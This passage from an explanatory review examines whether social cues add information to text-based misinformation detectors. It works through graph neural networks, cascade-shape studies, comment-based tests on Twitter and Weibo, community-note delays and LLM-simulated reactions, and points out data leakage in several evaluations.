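In the published equations, the third goal applies only to articles whose labels the program is given. A new article's position depends directly on its words and its publisher. The people who shared it can affect that position only indirectly, through what the program learned from other articles.

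TriFN labelled 86.4% of articles correctly on a BuzzFeed collection and 87.8% on a PolitiFact one. A text method based on psychological word categories reached 71.9% and 68.8%. But the collections had 182 and 240 articles, with a fifth of them used for testing, so a single test article could change the accuracy by two to three percentage points. The BuzzFeed articles also came from only nine publishers. With a random split, most publishers would have appeared in both training and test data, and the program could have gained accuracy by recognising the publishers.

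### How a graph neural network works

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. In misinformation detection, the nodes can be posts, accounts and publishers. An edge can mean that an account shared a post, that one account follows another, or that a publisher produced an article. Each node starts with a list of numbers called a vector. A post's vector might summarise its text, and an account's might contain its age, its follower count and a summary of its earlier posts.

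A graph neural network updates each vector using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, introduced a widely used version called GraphSAGE. With its simplest way of combining neighbours, one round works as follows:

1. For each node, the program collects the vectors of its neighbours, or of a random sample if there are many.
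2. It averages them, number by number.
3. It joins this average to the node's own vector, end to end.
4. It multiplies the result by a table of weights and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

As a formula, the new vector of node *v* is

**h**′(*v*) = σ( **W** · [ **h**(*v*) , mean of **h**(*u*) over the neighbours *u* ] )

where **h** is a node's current vector, **W** the table of weights and σ the simple function. After one round, a post's vector contains information about the accounts that shared it. After two, it also contains information about the accounts connected to those accounts. A classifier then turns the final vector into a probability of falsehood. Training adjusts **W** and the classifier together.

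Earlier methods learned a separate vector for every node, so they could not easily handle an account that appeared after training. GraphSAGE learns weights that apply to any node, so it can compute a vector for a new account from that account's features and neighbours. The account must still have some features or neighbours.

### A worked example with three sharers

Suppose each vector has only one number. For a post, the number is a falsehood score based on the text, here 30%. For an account, it is the share of its past shares that were false. Three accounts have shared the post, with records of 80%, 60% and 10%. Their average is

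(80% + 60% + 10%) / 3 = 50%

If the update gives equal weight to the post's own number and to this average, the new score is

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 40%

The sharers have raised the score by ten percentage points. A real network uses hundreds of numbers per node and learns the weights, but the simple version is enough to show what happens when the sharers change:

| Who shared the post | Average record | New score |
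|---|---|---|
| Accounts at 80%, 60% and 10% | 50% | 40% |
| One account at 80% | 80% | 55% |
| A thousand accounts at 80% | 80% | 55% |
| Nobody, with zero in place of the missing average | 0% | 15% |

An average does not depend on how many values went into it, so one account has the same effect as a thousand. This is a problem when cues are sparse, and a developer can reduce it by adding the number of sharers as a separate feature. The last row shows a worse problem. If the program replaces the missing average with zero, it treats a post without sharers as if perfectly reliable people had shared it. Here it should instead leave the text score at 30%.

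A second round brings in accounts that never shared the post. Suppose the account with the 10% record follows two accounts with records of 90%, and the other sharers have no neighbours that change their numbers. In the first round, the reliable account's number rises to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50%. In the second, the three sharers average about 63%, and the post's score rises from 40% to about 52%. The reliable sharer now counts against the post because of the accounts they follow. That may be justified if people tend to follow accounts like themselves, but it could be quite unfair to a journalist who follows conspiracy theorists for work.

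### Changing stances and users' histories

FANG, which Nguyen and colleagues first presented in 2020, applies GraphSAGE to a graph of articles, publishers and Twitter users. A user's starting vector comes from their profile description, and a publisher's from its homepage and "About Us" page. Edges show who follows whom, which publishers link to each other, and which publisher produced each article. Other edges connect users to articles and are labelled with the user's stance and the time since publication.

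FANG then processes the reactions to an article in order. A second network combines each user's vector with the stance and time of their reaction, and learns how much weight to give each reaction. For fake news, 68% of the weight went to reactions in the first 12 hours, compared with 48% for real news.

FANG reached a ROC AUC of 0.752 on 1,054 articles. It reached 0.718 without data on when reactions occurred, so timing seems to have helped. A text-only program reached 0.553, barely better than guessing, but it relied on word counts and averaged word vectors. The fine-tuned language models in *MANTIS* did far better than guessing on PolitiFact articles. Those results come from different data and use a different measure, but they suggest that much of FANG's advantage over text was due to the weakness of the text-only program.

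UPFD, the method of Dou and colleagues, looks more closely at what sharers usually post. The idea is that people tend to share stories that confirm what they already believe. Someone who often posts about election fraud, for instance, is more likely to share a false story about a stolen election. The method has four steps:

1. The program collects up to 200 recent tweets from every account that retweeted the story, nearly 20 million tweets in total.
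2. A language model turns each tweet into a vector, and the program averages these into one vector per account.
3. A graph neural network updates the vectors along the estimated route of the story, and the program averages all the nodes into a single vector.
4. The program joins this to a vector for the article's text, and a classifier makes the prediction.

Half the articles in each test collection were fake:

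| Input | Accuracy, PolitiFact | Accuracy, GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Article text only, best result | 76.5% | 85.8% |
| Graph with account profiles in place of earlier tweets | 77.4% | 92.2% |
| UPFD, with earlier tweets | 84.6% | 97.2% |

The improvement from profiles to tweets suggests that a person's usual subjects are more informative than their follower count or account age. But three features of the data make the results hard to apply to a live platform.

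On GossipCop, the program may have learned to recognise the followers of E! Online, the source of all the real stories.

The tweets were also the most recent at the time of collection, not the last 200 before each share. For older stories, some could have been written after the share, or even after a fact-check. A detector working on a new post would not have those later tweets.

The last difficulty is that tweets from suspended and deleted accounts were no longer available. Dou and colleagues replaced them with random tweets from other people who had shared the same story. This kept the cascade intact, but it gave the missing users the interests of other sharers. If accounts that spread misinformation are more likely to disappear, some of the most informative users were represented by other people's tweets.

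### The case for social cues

Supporters of social cues argue that these cues avoid the main weakness of style, its poor transfer to new languages and topics. Monti, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning*, argue that patterns of spread are independent of language and hard for individual users to manipulate. A retweet tree needs no translation, but some social cues do depend on language, such as the profile descriptions that FANG uses and the tweets that UPFD uses.

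A second argument is that a crowd may know things that no search engine can find. Tucker's post about the buses could have reached a driver, a passenger or the company that hired them. Castillo and colleagues recall that after the 2010 earthquake in Chile, Twitter users questioned false information much more than true information. But this knowledge helps only if the right people see a post and reply. The two Weibo posts with the same rumour and opposite comments show that a crowd can also be confidently wrong.

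The best argument for user-based cues is that the same communities repeatedly share falsehoods. In Monti and colleagues' data, users who mostly shared true stories and users who mostly shared false ones tended to form two separate groups. If that pattern lasts, the people who share a story can help a detector judge it, even when the topic is new. *ExFake* (2023) calls user-based cues the most important kind of social context because users create and spread fake news.

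### A true story that unreliable accounts share

The obvious objection to such a detector is that it judges a post by who shares it. Early in 2021, the South Florida Sun Sentinel reported that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, and the Chicago Tribune republished the article. According to Michigan Public (2021), the article was factual and noted that no link between the vaccine and the death had been found. Nearly 54 million Facebook users in the United States viewed the Tribune link between January and March. *Facebook's Most Viewed Article Contributed To Vaccine Doubt* (Tech Newsday, 2021) reports that several of the accounts that shared it were raising doubts about the vaccine.

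Nobody has published the records of those accounts, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the article gets a falsehood score of 10% from its text, and on average 70% of its sharers' past shares were false. Weighting the two figures equally raises the score to 40%. A platform that sends everything above 20% to a reviewer would waste some of the reviewer's time, while one that automatically limits the reach of everything above 30% would suppress an accurate newspaper report. A source cue would help here because the article came from two established newspapers, but it would not protect a local blogger who reported the same facts.

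Sharers' records are still useful on average, a point also made in defence of style, but the errors would not fall evenly across subjects. WSHU (2021) reported in March that a story about someone dying after a vaccination had been among the most popular vaccine articles on social media on almost half the days of that year so far. If unreliable accounts regularly share true stories of this kind, the detector will repeatedly overestimate the chance that they are false. The stories' authors can't prevent this, because they do not choose who shares their work.

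The objection is weaker if the detector is judging a post rather than the article it links to. Someone could share the accurate Tribune article with a caption saying that the vaccine killed the doctor. The caption would be misleading, because the medical examiner later found too little evidence to determine whether the vaccine had played a role. If the sharer has a long record of false vaccine claims, that record is relevant evidence about the caption. A detector should therefore score the article and the caption separately, and give the sharer's record much more weight for the caption.

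## Whether social cues add information to the text

A social cue adds information to the text only if, among posts with similar text, it appears at different rates with false posts and true ones. A cue can therefore correlate strongly with whether posts are true and still be useless to a detector that already uses the text.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts have alarming wording, and half of those are false. Of the 800 calm posts, 10% are false. People widely share 60% of the alarming posts and 10% of the calm ones, regardless of whether they are true.

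| Posts | Number | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All widely shared | 200 | 68 | 34% |
| All others | 800 | 112 | 14% |
| Alarming, widely shared | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| Alarming, others | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Calm, widely shared | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Calm, others | 720 | 72 | 10% |

A detector that sees only the shares should give a widely shared post a 34% chance of being false and any other post 14%. A detector that knows the wording should ignore the shares. In information theory, the measure of what a cue adds is conditional mutual information:

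I(truth; social | text) = H(truth | text) − H(truth | text, social)

H is the average remaining uncertainty about whether a post is true. In the example, the two terms are equal, so the shares add no information to the text.

Researchers usually train one detector on the text and another on the text plus social cues, then compare their scores on the same test items. The gain from social cues depends partly on how well the text-only detector extracts information from the text. Social cues can add more when that detector is weak, like the text model that Nguyen and colleagues compared with FANG.

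### How false stories spread

The best-known evidence for spread cues comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*. They examined about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017 and measured four properties:

- size, the number of users involved
- depth, the number of retweet steps from the original tweet to the most distant user
- maximum breadth, the largest number of users at any one depth
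- structural virality, the average number of steps between two users in the cascade, which is low if everyone retweets the original and high if the story passes along chains.

False stories scored higher on all four measures. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The odds of a retweet were 70% higher for false stories, even after controlling for the original poster's account age, activity, follower count and verified status.

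Fact-checkers may choose unusual stories, so three students also investigated 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. Where the students agreed on a verdict, the differences between true and false cascades were nearly the same as in the fact-checked sample.

These results show that a story's spread is related to its truth, but not that spread adds information beyond the text. The researchers controlled for who posted a story but not for its content. They also found that false stories were more novel than true ones, relative to the tweets users had seen in the previous 60 days. If novelty attracts retweets, the number of retweets partly duplicates information that a program could get from the wording.

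Emotional wording might create a similar overlap, but the evidence is ambiguous. Using the same collection of cascades, Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) found in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media* that a one-standard-deviation increase in positive language was associated with false rumours reaching 61% more users. They interpret this as an effect of the rumour's own language, but describe extracting the emotions from replies. The overlap may therefore be between two social cues, replies and retweets.

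### Cascades of equal size

Cascades of different sizes are hard to compare by shape. When everyone retweets the original post directly, the structural virality of the cascade is 1.6 with four retweets and 1.98 with 100, although the pattern is the same. Bigger cascades also tend to be deeper and broader. Johan Ugander explains in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news* that a widely read story must have travelled through many direct shares, long chains or a mixture of the two.

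Juul and Ugander (2021, *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*) compared true and false Twitter cascades that had reached the same number of people. The differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. Videos, images, news and petitions still spread in different shapes at equal size, so the method can detect such differences where they exist.

Their explanation is that false stories are more infectious, meaning that each person who sees one is more likely to pass it on, but otherwise spread in much the same way. A simple model shows how this can produce large differences in size and none in shape. Suppose each sharer leads to *R* further shares on average, with *R* below 1. The average cascade then contains

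1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

users, which is 5 if *R* is 0.8 and 10 if *R* is 0.9. A modest increase in infectiousness doubles the size.

Now take a cascade of exactly three users. It can be a chain, in which the second user retweets the first and the third retweets the second, or a fork, in which both retweet the first. If the number of shares that each user prompts follows a Poisson distribution, the probabilities are

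P(chain) = *R*e^−*R* × *R*e^−*R* × e^−*R* = *R*²e^−3*R*

P(fork) = ½*R*²e^−*R* × e^−*R* × e^−*R* = ½*R*²e^−3*R*

In this model, a three-person cascade is twice as likely to be a chain as a fork, whatever the value of *R*. Its shape therefore can't be used to infer how infectious the story is, and the same holds for larger cascades.

Ugander describes the idea of platforms warning users about stories that have passed through many people. If false and true stories of the same size have nearly the same depth, such warnings would mostly flag popular stories. Size may still be a useful cue, but a cascade reaches its full size only after everyone in it has seen the story.

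*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) also matches cascades on size when measuring how a correction from other users changes the shape of later sharing on X.

True and false rumours may also differ in how sharing changes over the life of a cascade. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* analyses about 3.7 million retweets and finds that sharing declines with a cascade's age, more steeply for false rumours, and with depth, more steeply for true ones. The main model allows for differences between users and between cascades, but does not match cascades on size. The results are also averages, so even real differences may be too small to help a detector judge one post.

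One study of news articles seems to support using the shape of a sharing network as a cue. In *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information*, Pierri, Piccardi and Ceri (2020) trained simple classifiers on the shapes of 12,753 sharing networks, grouped into three size bands. ROC AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93, and the classifiers did best on the largest networks.

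However, the labels were based on the publisher, so every article from a list of misleading sites counted as misleading, including satire and accurate clickbait. Anyone with that list could have recovered every label from the article's web address. The network shapes may well reflect the communities that follow particular sites, but they could add no information about the label once the site was known. The size bands were also wide (one covered 100 to 1,000 users), so differences in size within a band could still have helped the classifiers.

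The measured shape of a cascade also depends on guesswork, because Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster and researchers must infer the path it took. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) compares the distributions of structural virality that different inference methods produce. Some pairs of methods differ by about 0.2, measured as the largest gap between their cumulative distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. In the students' sample from Vosoughi and colleagues, the gap between false and true stories was only 0.066. The two studies use different data, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of method could easily matter more than whether the story is true.

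### Networks with random links

Graph neural networks might detect patterns that a cascade's depth and breadth don't capture. Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, tested this on the cascades that Dou and colleagues had prepared from FakeNewsNet, where half the articles were fake. They compared five graph networks with a model that received the same features but no information about who was connected to whom.

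| Model | Accuracy, GossipCop | Accuracy, PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Best graph network | 96.1% ± 1.6 | 82.7% ± 5.5 |
| Four other graph networks | 91.2% to 91.7% | 70.5% to 82.1% |
| Model blind to links | 90.8% ± 3.0 | 74.3% ± 7.4 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. In the text, Karn and Jensen give the blind model 93.9% and 80.9%, which would narrow the gap between it and the best network to about two points. They conclude that links contribute little, citing overlapping margins of error. In the table, the margins overlap on PolitiFact but not on GossipCop, so the best network does seem to have a real advantage on GossipCop.

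That advantage may not come from the links. The best network combines its graph output with a separate set of text features, which the other four do not do. On GossipCop, those four beat the blind model by less than one point.

Karn and Jensen then changed the data to see what the models relied on. When they rewired the links at random, accuracy stayed above 90% on GossipCop, and most models stayed well above 70% on PolitiFact. When they shuffled the features among articles and accounts, two of the networks did no better than guessing on GossipCop.

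Two other networks still reached about 80% there with shuffled features. Karn and Jensen suspect that these networks used the size or density of the cascades. This fits Juul and Ugander's finding that size matters more than shape, but whether larger cascades indicate false or true stories may depend on the collection. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories had larger cascades, whereas Karn and Jensen report that fake GossipCop stories often soon stop spreading. Distrusting large cascades, like distrusting older accounts, may therefore work on one collection and fail on another.

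The graph networks may also have had little structure to learn from. On average, 77% of the sharers in a GossipCop cascade and 61% in a PolitiFact cascade connect directly to the article. The graph networks easily beat the blind model on artificial data with clearly different structures and meaningless features, so they can use links that carry information. But one class consisted of stars and the other of densely connected groups, a much sharper contrast than is likely in real news.

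### Who shared the story

Karn and Jensen's result concerns the shape of a story's spread and does not show whether it matters who shared the story. Their blind model, which ignores links, averages the features of the article and all the accounts that shared it. A GossipCop cascade has 58 nodes on average, so the article typically contributes less than 2% of the averaged features and the sharers contribute the rest. A model that ignores links can therefore still depend heavily on social cues.

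Karn and Jensen would have needed a third model that used only the article's features to measure what the sharers add. Dou and colleagues made a similar comparison, and sharers' earlier tweets raised accuracy on GossipCop by about 11 points. The two studies suggest that a list of sharers contains most of the useful information and that the path the article took between them adds little. However, both studies use the same cascades, so both may be measuring whether an article's sharers are fans of E! Online.

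### Tests on later rumours

A random split can make a detector look good by putting near-copies of the test posts in its training data. In Weibo 16, Mu and colleagues found nine posts similar to the false rumour about the actor's death. Under a random split, a model correctly classified all of those in the test set, but its training data could have included other versions of the rumour.

Their chronological split uses the oldest 70% of posts for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 20% for testing. To see how much this split changes the material, they divided the number of distinct words found in both training and test posts by the number found in either. On Twitter15, this overlap was 19.6% with a random split and 11.2% with a chronological one. For comments on Weibo 16, it barely changed, from 26.7% to 26.2%. People apparently keep reacting to rumours in similar words even as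 the rumours change with the news.

The table compares a text model with models that also use comments. The model that used comments was a graph neural network for Twitter15 and, for Weibo, a language model that processed the comments in sequence.

| Dataset | Test posts | Text only | Text and comments | Comments only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | Random | 61.5% | 83.8% | Not tested |
| Twitter15 | Later | 36.6% | 41.5% | Not tested |
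| Weibo 16 | Random | 91.8% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Weibo 16 | Later | 88.9% | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| Weibo 20 | Random | 92.0% | 95.9% | 92.5% |
| Weibo 20 | Later | 73.8% | 85.0% | 85.1% |

Guessing gives 24.0% on Twitter15 and about 50% on the Weibo sets. On Twitter15, the comment network's advantage over the text model shrinks from 22 points on a random split to 5 on later posts, or about 15 tweets in a test set of roughly 300. That 5-point gap alone could be due to chance, but the network also beat the text model by 11 points on later Twitter16 posts, and by 13 and 9 points when Mu and colleagues trained on the newest posts in each collection and tested on the oldest. The network therefore probably has some real advantage, though a much smaller one than the random split shows. It is unclear how much of that advantage comes from the comments, because the two models also process the original text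 differently.

The Weibo results show the opposite. Adding comments to the text gains about four points in the random tests, but six and eleven points on later rumours. Comments alone do about as well as comments and text together, so the text adds almost nothing to the comments.

One reason is that many commenters had already called the rumours false. Mu and colleagues found words such as "false", "really?" and "truth" unusually often under false rumours. Weibo 16 has about 800 comments per post, so a model could often repeat a judgement that people had already made. Repeating it is still useful, especially if a platform has not acted on the comments, but much less so before the comments arrive.

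The advantage also varies by period. When Mu and colleagues trained models on the newest Weibo 16 posts and tested them on the oldest, the models scored 73.0% with comments alone, 80.9% with text alone and 79.2% with both. A single chronological split is therefore weak evidence of how a cue will perform in other periods, even if it is more realistic than a random split.

### Why Weibo flatters account cues

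Mu and colleagues also tested a model that used only profile features, such as follower count, verification status and number of earlier posts. It correctly classified 93.6% of later posts in Weibo 16, more than the text model did, but only 37.5% of later posts in Twitter15.

Much of this gap probably comes from how researchers collected the Weibo data. The non-rumours come from mainstream media accounts, which tend to have a badge, many followers and a long history of posts. A program can do very well by recognising media accounts without learning which ordinary users tell the truth.

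The same rule would fail in an ordinary feed. In a feed of 1,000 posts, for example, 50 might come from mainstream media, all of them true, and 950 from ordinary users, 100 of them false. A program that flags every post from a non-media account as false would catch all 100 false posts but also flag 850 true ones. Its accuracy would be 15%, although it would be almost perfect on data built like Weibo 16.

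The comments may also reflect what kind of account posted the message rather than whether it is true. Mu and colleagues found more words about daily life in comments under the non-rumours, but this may be how people usually respond to news organisations. To test whether the text or the comments reveal falsehood, researchers would need true and false posts from the same kinds of account.

Twitter15 allows a partial check because it labels non-rumours as a separate class. With a random split, the profile model could often recognise the accounts behind ordinary posts (F1 of 0.61 for non-rumours) but almost never identified a false rumour (F1 of 0.05).

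### Follower counts, timing and likes

Simple social measurements add less when the text model is stronger. Savatteri, Vidal-Gorène and Cafiero (2025), in *What Signals Really Matter for Misinformation Tasks?*, studied series of tweets about PolitiFact articles. They used RoBERTa to convert each tweet's text into numbers and, in some models, added the delay since the first tweet, the user's follower and following counts, verification status and likes.

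A simple classifier that used only the text reached an F1 of 0.899 for fake news. The best model that combined text with social measurements reached 0.906. The text classifier had the higher ROC AUC (0.971 against 0.965), so it was slightly better at ranking false stories above true ones. The combined model's small gain in F1 may be unrelated to followers or likes, because that model was also more complex and processed the tweets in order.

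These results come from random splits and do not fully separate content from social cues. People wrote the tweets when they shared an article, so the "text" may include their reactions as well as the article's headline. Follower counts may add little because the sharers' words are already more informative.

Savatteri and colleagues describe text as primary and the numbers as complementary. They compared text alone, numbers alone and both together within the same model, but only to predict which stories would collect many likes. A good predictor of popularity may not predict falsehood well, so the comparison doesn't show whether the numbers help with detection.

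They also tested a text-only model on EVONS, a collection of 92,969 news articles, and it labelled 99.1% correctly. Social cues could add at most 0.9 percentage points to that score, so the dataset is of little use for measuring what they contribute. The score may reflect the publishers' styles, since the researchers warn that fake-news models can learn to recognise sources instead of falsehood.

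### Which social cues add information

The best evidence that social cues add information to the text is for comments. When Mu and colleagues tested models on later Weibo rumours, models that used comments outperformed those that used only the text. The evidence is strongest for comments that already dispute a claim, and the media accounts in the data probably exaggerate the benefit. The next-best evidence is for the identity of the sharers, which produced a large gain on GossipCop, but only in a test with a random split and real stories from a single outlet.

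The evidence that the shape of spread adds information is weak, since most of the difference between true and false stories disappears when their cascades are the same size, and replacing real links with random ones does little harm to detection. Follower counts, badges and likes seem to add very little to a good text model. Cascade size may add something, but none of these studies tested it against a strong text model on later stories.

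A better test would run the same text model with and without each social cue, on later posts from comparable accounts, and would include only reactions made before the judgement. It would also need recent data and a text model that can search the web, because the Twitter and Weibo posts in these tests date from 2020 or earlier and none of the text models could look for evidence. Search might find the same corrections that commenters post, and comments would then add less than they did on Weibo. They would still help when a commenter knows something that a search can't find.

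## The first minutes and hours, before reactions arrive

Reactions to a post come from people who have already seen it. A detector that waits for more reactions will usually be more accurate, but the platform then has fewer people left to warn.

How much the delay costs depends on how fast posts spread. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite an average half-life of 6.25 hours for reposts, meaning that half of a post's reposts come within that time. If sharing declines at a steady rate, the proportion of reposts already made after *t* hours is

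1 − 2^(−*t*/6.25)

| Time since posting | What a detector can use by then | Reposts already made |
|---|---|---|
| None | Text, images, the author's account, the publisher's record | 0% |
| 5 minutes | Some views and likes, perhaps a reply | 1% |
| 2 hours | For popular posts, many comments and sharers | 20% |
| 6 hours | For popular posts, a cascade with a measurable shape | 49% |
| 18 hours | For a few posts, a correction written by other users | 86% |
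| 1 day | Most of the cascade, and often news reports about the claim | 93% |
| 4 days | For some claims, a professional fact-check | Nearly 100% |

The four-day figure is from *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), which cites it as the median delay between a false story's first appearance and a fact-check during the 2022 US midterm elections. The percentages are only a rough guide, because some posts stop spreading within minutes and others continue for weeks.

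Suppose a warning stops all further sharing of a post. A detector that catches 60% of false posts as soon as they appear then prevents 60% of their reposts. A detector that waits two hours has to catch 75% of false posts to do equally well, because 20% of the reposts have already happened (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6). A detector that waits a day prevents only 7% of the reposts even if it catches every false post.

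A platform can also judge a post more than once. If the detector catches 60% of false posts immediately and another 20% after two hours, when 80% of their reposts are still to come, it prevents 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 76% of the reposts. Whether the second check is worthwhile depends on how quickly detection improves as reactions arrive.

### Detection hour by hour

Monti and colleagues measured this improvement on Twitter stories from 2013 to 2018. They started with 1,084 claims that fact-checkers had judged and found 1,129 URLs of articles that supported or denied them. They gave an article the same verdict as a claim it supported and the opposite verdict to a claim it denied. About 83% of the articles counted as true. Tweets linking to the articles formed 158,951 cascades, averaging only 2.79 tweets each.

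Their graph neural network used the tweets' words, the profiles and activity of the users who posted them, the links between those users, and the estimated path each story took. In one test it classified each article using all the cascades that linked to it, about 141 on average, and in a harder test it used only a single cascade. With data from the first 24 hours of spread, the ROC AUC was 92.7% for whole articles and 88.3% for single cascades.

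The researchers then cut the data off at each hour from 0 to 24 and trained a separate model each time. For whole articles, performance jumped between hour zero and hour one and passed 90% after about two hours. The last 22 hours added less than three percentage points. Performance levelled off at about 15 hours, when the articles had 86% of their first day's tweets. For single cascades, it levelled off at about seven hours, when 91% of the tweets had appeared. Waiting two hours may well be worthwhile for a popular article, but waiting longer for the best possible score is not.

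An error in the test may partly explain the jump in the first hour. The features included each original tweet's total replies, likes and retweets. The paper describes cutting off the cascades at each hour but does not mention doing the same for these totals. If the totals dated from the day of collection, the one-hour model had data on how popular each tweet later became.

The two-hour result also depends on how much a story has spread by then. The articles had about 390 tweets each on average, and a few had far more than the rest. If an article has only three tweets after two hours, a detector has much less social data to use.

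Authors' profiles and network features were the two most useful feature groups, and together they brought the AUC close to 90%. The author's profile is available at posting, so some of this performance does not require waiting for reactions. In the single-cascade test, removing the tweets' words improved performance by 4%. Tweets about the same article tend to use similar words, and the 15 most-shared articles accounted for 20% of the cascades, so the model had probably memorised those articles. The 88.3% comes from a model that ignored the tweets' words but still used the descriptions in users' profiles.

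These results held up fairly well over time. When the researchers trained on older articles and tested on newer ones, performance declined slightly after 180 days on whole articles and fell by 4% after 260 days on single cascades. The text models that Mu and colleagues tested on later Twitter rumours did much worse, although the data and measures differ.

### The cascades under six tweets

For the single-cascade test, Monti and colleagues dropped every cascade with fewer than six tweets because the model did better on larger ones. This left 5,976 of the 158,951 cascades, or less than 4%. Each dropped cascade had at least one tweet, so together they contained at least a third of all the tweets.

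The cut also relies on information a platform wouldn't have. Every cascade starts as one tweet, and the researchers could pick out those that would reach six tweets only because they knew what happened later. Their early results for single cascades therefore apply to tweets that were going to spread, which a live detector can't identify in advance.

The half-life formula suggests that few posts have useful spread cues within minutes. A post with five reposts after five minutes is on course for about 540, while one that has five after an hour is on course for about 48. A detector with high reported accuracy within five minutes must be classifying unusually popular posts or relying mainly on the text and the author.

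### Corrections written by other users

The most explicit social cue is a written correction. On X, users can propose a note that adds context to a post, and other users rate the note. It appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Meta uses a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States.

These notes usually arrive too late to help with early detection. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), posts on X got their first helpful note after a median of 15.3 hours and a mean of 65.7 hours. The mean is higher because some notes take many days. Arora and colleagues cite a more recent median of 18.1 hours. Laprevotte cites an average of 26 hours, along with evidence that about 80% of a post's engagement happens before a note appears.

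For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before someone wrote the first note, and another 7.2 hours before it received a verdict from raters. X has allowed AI programs to write notes since July 2025, which could shorten the first delay, but people still have to rate the notes.

The rating delay is partly a result of X's formula, which treats a new note as if it already had about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. In simplified form, a note's score is

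score = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 9)

where *k* is the number of ratings and *r* is their average after adjusting for the raters' views and generosity. The main scoring model requires at least 0.40. A note with an average of 0.5 therefore needs 36 ratings, and one with an average of 0.6 needs 18. This protects readers from notes that a few friends have praised, but a good note on an obscure post may never get enough ratings.

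Most proposed notes never appear. X published 91,670 (10.7%) of the 857,256 notes that users and AI programs wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. Laprevotte cites an earlier finding that 91% of posts with a proposed note never show one. Across all X posts from one week in May 2026, Arora and colleagues found 1,860 pairs of posts and helpful notes, or about 266 a day.

Meta publishes about 6% of proposed notes, according to a September 2025 company update reported by The Decoder. No comparable figure for its delays is public, though Meta confidentially gave its average time to consensus to the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation policies. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) concludes that delays and the small number of published notes raise serious doubts about how well the system can address harmful misinformation.

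A missing note is very weak evidence that a post is true. If 10% of false posts eventually show a note and no true posts do, then even after all the notes have appeared, a missing note lowers the odds that a post is false by only 10%.

A better publication rule would help a little. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes X published earlier. In a test on past data, this rule added 35,945 notes, but for notes that X also published, the median time saved was only 0.9 hours.

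### Simulating the missing reactions

Some researchers use language models to write the reactions that a new post does not yet have.

In *DELL*, Wan, Feng and colleagues (2024) invent users by randomly combining seven attributes, including age, education and political leaning. A language model writes comments as each user, replies to other comments, and selects which conversations to join. Language models then analyse the article and the comments in six ways, for example by identifying emotions or retrieving Wikipedia passages about the people named. Each analysis goes into a separate graph neural network, and another language model combines the networks' predictions.

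In *Collaboration and Controversy Among Experts*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train a comment generator called CameRED on real comments. It has ten small modules and produces each comment with a random selection of modules whose outputs are similar, which makes the comments more varied. Part of the training brings the style of the generated comments closer to that of real ones. If a post has two real comments, the generator adds 14 more, so that the detector has the 16 it takes as input.

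Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Ahead of the Spread*, simulate the spread of a post as well as the comments. Their method, AVOID, works as follows:

1. A small text classifier estimates the probability *p* that the article is false. Its confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.
2. If the confidence is above a threshold, the classifier's answer stands. With a threshold of 80%, for example, articles at 95% or 3% would skip the simulation, while one at 60% would go through it.
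3. For the remaining articles, simulated users comment, like, forward the story or just read it. The researchers base these users on groups of real comments, and each has a memory of earlier stories.
4. A few simulated users, called verifiers, can also consult fact-checking tools and issue warnings.
5. A graph neural network processes the simulated spread, and a final classifier combines the result with the text.

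The table compares *DELL* and AVOID with the best rival method in each paper. The *DELL* scores are macro F1 and the AVOID scores are accuracy.

| Method | Dataset | Best rival | With simulated reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELL | Pheme (Twitter threads) | 79.9 | 82.0 |
| DELL | LLM-mis (includes machine-written news) | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| AVOID | PolitiFact | 92.6 | 96.0 |
| AVOID | GossipCop | 86.4 | 88.2 |
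| AVOID | Weibo | 91.8 | 93.6 |

*DELL* reports a largest improvement of 16.8%, which is a relative gain on a dataset of propaganda techniques. Only two of its seven datasets concern fake news, and the gains on those are 2.1 and 4.0 points. AVOID leads on PolitiFact by about five articles in a test set of roughly 150.

When detectors trained with 16 real comments per post had only two at test time, adding CameRED's generated comments raised scores by an average of 2.59 points across six detectors and four datasets. Some of this gain could come from restoring the number of comments used in training. But when the detectors had only two real comments in both training and testing, adding generated ones to both still raised scores by about 2.3 points on average, so restoring the number probably explains little of the gain.

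Gu and colleagues also compared AVOID with detectors that used real reactions. The table shows accuracy on a separate selection of articles with recorded spread:

| Method | Real reactions used | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method based on content | None | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| AVOID | None | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| Best method based on real spread | First 10% | 86.3% | 86.9% |
| Best method based on real spread | First 30% | 88.6% | 88.1% |

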